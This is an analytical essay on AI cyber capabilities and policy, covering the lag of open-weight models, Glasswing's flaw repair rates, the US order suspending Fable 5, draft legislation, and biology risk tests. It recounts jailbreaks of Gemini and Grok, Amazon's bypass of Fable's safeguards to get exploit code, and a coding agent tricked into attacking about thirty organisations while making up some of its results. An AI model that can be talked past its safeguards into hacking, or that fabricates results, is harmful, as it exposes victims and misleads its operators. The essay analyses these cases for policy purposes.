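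AISI measures the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding the leading closed models that did about equally well, and counting the months between the release dates. Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

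DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks after five months. But it did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. Open-weight models therefore seem further behind closed ones at long attacks than at single steps. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

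GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the April jump, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026.

Attackers may also get better results from these models than AISI did, because AISI made no special effort to bring out their full ability. The models are also cheap to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. But repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on a real network each failure might set off an alarm.

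### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The tests gave an early indication of whether open-weight models could repeat the April jump. The table gives the main results from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

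| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench: flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

On ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

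Kimi K3, the best open-weight model three and a half months after Mythos Preview's announcement, was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Mythos Preview had taken full control through 21 of the same 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so through any of them.

The gap was smaller on the simulated network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, and by July the open-weight model Kimi K3 had done so too. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 managed, which suggests a lag of about five months. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. As in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the network.

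The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would help an attacker less than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The weaker open-weight model may already be more useful to an attacker who can't get around Claude's refusals.

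GLM-5.2 can't build exploits as good as Mythos Preview's, so that finding doesn't mean attackers can already get them. But if an open-weight model reaches that level, its safeguards probably won't stop attackers.

### Other ways a lead ends

Closed rivals caught up faster. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no publicly available model could complete a simulated attack on a company from start to finish, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed one such simulation, The Last Ones.

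Attackers can get the same help from a rival's closed model only if its safeguards fail. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Developers can block a jailbreak once they know about it, but until then attackers can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's skill through distillation, though restricting the model makes this harder. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse than the American models at exploits. One possible reason is that public models refuse most exploit work, so a developer that trained on their answers would get many examples of good programming but very few exploits. If so, restricting the dangerous uses may preserve a lead in exploit skill even after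 the rest of the model is public.

Someone who stole the weights would immediately get all the model's abilities, including the blocked ones. A foreign intelligence service that did this would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the lead over that service could be gone while ordinary criminals were still months behind, and the developer might not know.

Attackers can also misuse a closed model without stealing it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The group had convinced the model that it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's results because it made some of them up. A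 developer can cut off this kind of access when it notices the misuse, which it can't do with stolen or published weights.

### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July, plus another 5,500 that it had found by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

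The larger figure comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Outsiders have little way to check either number, because much of the work was on the partners' own code.

Some partners have published their own results. Anthropic's May update reports that Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

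The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations also rose sharply. Epoch AI found that it was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep growing because flaws take time to reach the public record.

The increase doesn't show that defenders needed Mythos Preview, since they were also spending much more on searching. They did use the interval to look for flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed.

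### What got fixed

Companies that own their code and employ people to maintain it have made the fastest repairs. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of fixes into one release. Companies also used Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product called Claude Security. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code. The Opus 4.7 fixes also show that a good deal of repair work didn't require the restricted model.

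Open-source projects have been much slower to fix flaws. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws that the company's models have found in these projects, and Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, recorded its May figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
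| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports still waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates before publishing the November figures, so reports probably grew somewhat faster than the table shows. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

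The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low repair rate suspicious and complained that Anthropic would not release details and was asking people to trust it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses this with a public ledger that gives a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash to see whether Anthropic has rewritten the report, but this doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious.

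In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair because the larger number counts every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and maintainers haven't been told about most of them. The 217 comes from the ledger, where Anthropic reveals details only after a waiting period, while its dashboard lists 629 patches. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found those flaws first, but in the ledger Anthropic labels a flaw a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings.

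Even so, 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws is a poor result after seven months. In October, Anthropic (2026) itself wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding, and it takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But most of those records are only months old, and attackers had no open access to a model that would turn them into exploits. The finding does suggest that most repairs prevent no attack, since attackers use so few of the available flaws. Repairing the worst flaws first could therefore do much more good than the totals suggest. Maintainers may have been doing this, since by May they had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them (75 of 530), compared with 6% of all reported flaws.

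### What slows the repairs

Someone has to check that a flaw is real before anyone can write a fix. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

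Anthropic also sends some reports to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In October it launched a free scanning service for projects that sign up, which it describes in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of checking reports to the maintainers.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only finished patches. Maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws, so the true average is probably longer.

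AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview for this. But The Hacker News cites work by the software companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems. Someone still has to review the patches, and reviewers are already short of time.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix. Installation may be less of an obstacle than the number of flaws suggests. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that when the number of Microsoft flaws rises sharply, companies still have the same number of Microsoft products to update. One update can fix dozens of flaws, so the work of installing updates grows more slowly than the number of flaws.

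Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can use it to find the flaw it fixes. They then have to turn a known flaw into an exploit, the kind of work on which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. While few attackers have such a model, users have more time to install updates safely. If attackers widely get such models just after a burst of patches, they can quickly turn those patches into exploits against everyone who is slow to update.

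Disclosure deadlines shorten the time available to fix flaws. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A flaw found at the start of a four-month lead would therefore become public before the lead ends, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

### How repair speed and delay combine

As an illustration, suppose defenders know about a fixed set of flaws and repair them at a continuous rate of a fifth of the remaining flaws per month. The share repaired after *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the monthly rate, here 0.2. They have repaired 55% after four months and 75% after seven. The table shows results for other rates.

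| Monthly repair rate | Repaired after 4 months | Repaired after 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 11% | 19% |
| 10% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 55% | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 94% |

The lowest rate roughly matches Anthropic's open-source figures. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 more of the reported flaws. That is about 100 a month, or a little over 3% of the average backlog of around 3,000. This estimate is crude because the backlog may not have grown steadily and Anthropic misses some patches.

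The share of flaws repaired depends on the repair rate multiplied by the length of the lead, so doubling either has the same effect. Defenders have more control over the rate, since the length of the lead depends largely on what rivals do. Extending a lead from four months to seven lets defenders repair another 20% of the flaws at the 20% rate, but only another 8% at the 3% rate. At the 3% rate, they would need about 27 months to repair the 55% that they could repair in four months at the 20% rate.

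People also keep finding new flaws. Suppose defenders start with 1,000 known flaws, repair them at the 20% rate and find another 100 each month. After four months, 725 remain, compared with 449 if no new flaws were found. After seven months, 623 remain, compared with 247. The number eventually levels off at 500, when defenders repair flaws as fast as they find them. At the 3% rate, the list grows to about 1,260 after four months and 1,440 after seven. Open-source maintainers have also had a growing list, with roughly 650 new reports and 100 patches a month.

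Most of the flaws added to the list were in the software before anyone found them, so a longer list doesn't mean the software has become less safe. But an attacker with an equally good model could find them too, so counting only the original 1,000 would make the software look safer than it is.

The benefit shrinks further when users are slow to install fixes. If defenders have written fixes for 55% of the flaws and users have installed 60% of those fixes, users are protected from 33% of the flaws.

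Defenders' priorities also depend on which skill attackers gain first. In July, Kimi K3 could already sometimes take over a badly secured network. Organisations can prepare for that without waiting for anyone to discover a new flaw. Anthropic recommends multi-factor login, safer default settings and thorough logs, partly because these help even when a patch is late. Many organisations could do much of this within a four-month lead, without access to Mythos Preview.

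Kimi K3 was much further from building full exploits for a modern browser, and browser makers have professional staff who can repair flaws quickly. A delay of several months can therefore help browsers a lot, as Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest. It helps much less with software that depends on a few overworked volunteers. If about 3% of known flaws are repaired each month, a seven-month lead leaves roughly four-fifths of them unrepaired. Paying more people to check reports and write patches would help these projects more than a few extra months of restriction. Uren's advice to prepare for a world in which everyone has such a model is most urgent for people who use this software.

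## When a government imposes the restriction

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview. Nine weeks later it judged, also on its own, that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. The US government overruled that judgment three days after Fable 5 launched. Officials reversed their decision by the end of June, but in the meantime they also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to a short list of customers.

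### From a voluntary scheme to a shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for checking models before release. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, would decide based on classified tests of the model's hacking skill. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together.

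Tech Policy Press reports that a draft from May had allowed 90 days, and that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The final order ruled out an FDA-style system with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorised a compulsory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the scheme was formally voluntary but still created a substantial government system for reviewing models.

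The order also addressed slow repairs. It directed officials to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, just after the 60 days began. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

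Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, then found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

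### The return of the models

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version without cyber safeguards came back before the version with them. This makes some sense if officials mainly wanted to control who used the model, because they could check a short list of American organisations but not the general public.

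On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the government had asked for a limited preview for partners whose participation OpenAI had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer.

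OpenAI had concluded that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It agreed to the request but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The executive order made participation voluntary, but Commerce had just taken a rival's best models off the market, which gave OpenAI a good reason to agree. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, without any law or oversight. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

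Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

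### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Commerce did not publish the letter or explain it. Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only spoken evidence of a bypass. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it.

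The order is easier to defend than this silence suggests. Anthropic's case for selling Fable 5 rested on the model's safeguards. An official who heard within days that someone had bypassed them could not immediately tell what else the method would unlock. If it had unlocked the model's full ability to build exploits, every day the model stayed online would have been dangerous, whereas the public could manage for a while without a product released three days earlier. This argument justifies a short emergency pause better than it justifies 18 days of controls.

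Anthropic had also helped make the government's case. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology and science advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though Sacks granted that the warning was partly true. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus says of Anthropic's publicity that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

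Anthropic replied that the bypass did not unlock a wide range of attacks and that the flaws found with it were minor. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic was testing its own product, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the order had a factual basis. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which shut Fable down. The department therefore employed some of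 the people best placed to judge the bypass, but it has not explained what part they played in the decision.

### Export law applied to a hosted model

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. In Anthropic's case, it apparently used the same power against all non-Americans, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

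The link between finding software flaws and weapons of mass destruction isn't obvious, and outsiders can't examine Commerce's reasoning because they haven't seen its letter. Other developers also didn't know which weakness had triggered the order or how to avoid a similar one.

The law is also awkward to apply to a hosted model. Fable's users never receive a copy of the model, so the order treated the use of a service as an export. The order also covered "deemed exports", which occur when a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies might have to trace every internal tool or automated agent that could pass a foreign employee's request to the model. The law firm knew of no earlier case of the United States applying export controls to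 a particular frontier model.

Nationality is also a poor way to sort users by danger. An American criminal can use a bypass as well as a foreign criminal can, while a British hospital checking its software is no threat. Commerce probably used nationality because export law allowed it to, and the worldwide shutdown followed only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

The licence requirement was also hard to reconcile with the government's stated policy. The executive order's clause against compulsory licences covers only the voluntary scheme, so it did not prevent Commerce from imposing the requirement under another law ten days later. But a developer that had read the clause would have had little reason to expect this.

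Some observers suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company is challenging in court. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are some evidence that caution was the motive, since they affected a rival too. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its model launched, rather than an order after launch as it did with Anthropic.

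### Who lost access

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. Some of Anthropic's early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, which partners could use without blocks on exploit work. The version the public lost did have those blocks.

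Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The cause may have been the separate supply-chain dispute rather than the export order. The agency was supposed to judge which models were dangerous, and the loss left part of it unable to use one of the most dangerous models.

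Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading AI developer now depend on a privilege that another state can withdraw in days. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. The fallback could work against the purpose of the order, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. If allies prepare for the next shutdown this way, more of the world's defensive work will move to models that the US government can't restrict.

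The order might also drive away researchers. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected it to persuade many Chinese-born staff at American developers to go home. Anthropic restored access too soon for anyone to see whether he was right.

### Perfection or comparison with rivals

The government and Anthropic could have agreed on every fact about the Amazon report and still reached opposite decisions if they used different standards for withdrawing a model. One working bypass is enough to withdraw a model if its safeguards have to be perfect, but not if the model only has to add no danger beyond what rivals already offer and the bypass reveals only information users can already get from GPT-5.5.

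No developer can meet a standard that requires perfect safeguards. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in narrow ways, and that recalling models for this would halt nearly all releases. The standard also penalises caution. Fable has a wide safety margin, so someone can bypass its safeguards without reaching anything dangerous. GPT-5.5 gave the same help without any bypass, so nobody could say its safeguards had failed. A developer that feared a recall for every bypass might do better to block less.

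Comparing a model with its rivals is the better way to decide whether to recall it, but this standard has weaknesses. Every developer can defend its model by pointing to the others, and each release raises the level that the next must exceed to count as dangerous. The comparison also depends on how hard the testers tried. Amazon's report showed some of what a bypass could get from Fable, but not the most that anyone could get. AISI's testers had apparently got further, which was a better reason for concern than a list of minor flaws.

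Anthropic has proposed a scale for deciding how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could learn the technique

The overall score depends heavily on how the individual scores are combined, which Anthropic's outline doesn't specify. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3, and a bypass scores 0 for added capability, 1 for breadth, and 3 each for ease and discoverability. Adding these gives 7 out of 12, which looks fairly serious, but multiplying them gives zero. Multiplication is more accurate here, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm, however easy it is or however many people know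 it.

Someone also has to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic sells the model, Amazon is one of Anthropic's backers, and the administration was in a legal dispute with the company, so each had a reason to exaggerate the bypass or play it down. Neither Anthropic nor the government had published a rule that an outsider could have used to judge it instead.

### Proposals for a settled procedure

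Anthropic's complaint in June was about procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress were already working on such a process. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that month that would have required developers to be more open about their models, report serious safety incidents and submit to independent checks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal plan so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed that override. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

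In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours.

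Under these rules, the June order would almost certainly have failed. Commerce would have had to explain its evidence to a judge, and a handful of minor flaws that other models could find falls far short of $1 billion in damage. But the same rules might also have kept Commerce from restricting a much more dangerous release. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April with no safeguards, Commerce would have had to prove an imminent danger before anyone had attacked. Thousands of break-ins at small companies could together cost far more than $1 billion even if each cost far less, so the outcome might depend on whether the judge added them up.

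Critics think the bill protects developers too much. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

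Hashim also complains that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override several state laws, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. He praises its provisions on developers' security and its coverage of containment failures, which the Hugging Face break-in had made urgent. But he sees the bill as the work of a company that had suffered from an unpredictable government and wanted protection from it.

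An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

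## Whether the argument extends to biology and cryptography

Anthropic's draft bill covers biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, but its case for withholding Mythos Preview was about software, where a delay gives defenders time to write fixes. Models have improved less at the biology an attacker would need than at hacking, and human immune systems can't be patched the way software can. In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, replacements for the older methods already exist, but organisations will need years to install them everywhere.

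### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's scaling policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. As of April 2026, a model would reach it if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, work towards a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

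In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the wording, and by July it had. The Opus 5 system card defines CB-2 as the ability to substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. This definition is clearer but harder to meet. A model that let an expert team work twice as fast could be dangerous without replacing anyone on the team.

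Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos Preview or Opus 5 had reached CB-1, so it gave both models the protections CB-1 calls for. It concluded that neither had reached CB-2. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field.

### What the biology tests found

More than a dozen specialists questioned a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards and rated its help to an attacker from 0 to 4. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability. For CB-2, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the specialists. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. The specialists found that the model could do weeks of reading across several fields in one session but was bad at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. Several thought it helped most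 in subjects they knew least about, though one of them warned that people are also less likely to notice mistakes in those subjects.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons experience, had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a hard-to-make virus already described in published research. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten using Opus 4.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, but it had four days to finish instead of three. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

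A protocol with four fatal mistakes fails, as does one with seven, so the improvement is better evidence of a trend than of a present danger. The trend could still lead to a sudden change, as it did with exploits. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at each point, the chance of a protocol with no fatal mistakes would be 0.03% at an average of 6.6 mistakes, 0.7% at 4.3, and 15% at 1.8, which is Anthropic's threshold for a notable result.

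Gary Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was no better at biology than its predecessor. Anthropic's figures partly support him.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First long virology task (score out of 1) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task (score out of 1) | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images (score out of 1) | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Fatal mistakes per protocol (fewer is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 |

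The gains on the long tasks are too small to mean much. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and the graders judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. It did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of getting past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. But it clearly improved on the image questions, where both models beat the experts' average of 0.221, and it probably improved on the protocol. Marcus's claim is therefore too strong, though he is right that nothing in biology resembled the jump from two Firefox exploits to 181.

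Mythos Preview did well on a biology task that was largely programming and data analysis. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, had asked 57 skilled people to predict how well unfamiliar genetic sequences would work and to design better ones. The model's average score was in the top quarter of the human results on both parts. It improved moderately on Opus 4.6, as one would expect if general training helps most where a dangerous skill overlaps with ordinary technical work.

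Hacking may have improved so much faster because models get quicker feedback on it during training. A computer can check an exploit automatically, whereas checking a biological plan may take weeks in a laboratory. General progress can therefore produce one hazardous capability long before another, so a developer can't infer a model's biological risk from its hacking scores.

### Restriction without a patch

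Biological risk alone would not have led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it said this judgment carried substantial uncertainty. To control the risk from known weapons, it relied on classifiers that screened exchanges in real time. This screening applied even to Project Glasswing's partners, who could use the model's hacking skills without such blocks.

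Blocking suits biology because few people need the most dangerous material. A hospital has no reason to design a pathogen, whereas any organisation with a website may want to test its own cyber defences. Vaccine researchers are an exception, since they may ask the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic therefore lets some users apply for exemptions from the classifiers and controls who gets them, as in its plan for biology researchers using Fable 5. The classifiers can still block far too much for everyone else, as Fable 5's did at launch.

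The argument for a temporary delay is much weaker in biology, because it depends on defenders making repairs in the meantime. Developing a vaccine against a known threat can take years, and nobody can prepare one for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. A biological restriction therefore has to last much longer, which is difficult when open-weight models are only months behind and often have weak safeguards.

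Laboratory work provides some protection that software lacks, because an attacker has to obtain materials and carry out delicate procedures that are hard to learn from text. Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between the plan and its execution. Governments could use a delay in release to tighten checks on DNA orders, for example. Removing dangerous text from training data also works better for biology than for hacking.

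The need for laboratory work reduces the total danger, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share of it that a model adds. If nine in ten groups with a sound plan fail in the laboratory, a model that quadruples the number of sound plans still quadruples the number of successful attacks. Such attacks would be very rare, but one could kill far more people than a wave of computer break-ins. That is a reason to keep strong classifiers in place even while the evidence of danger is weaker than for hacking.

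### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could break two of the most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so organisations have begun moving to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on different problems.

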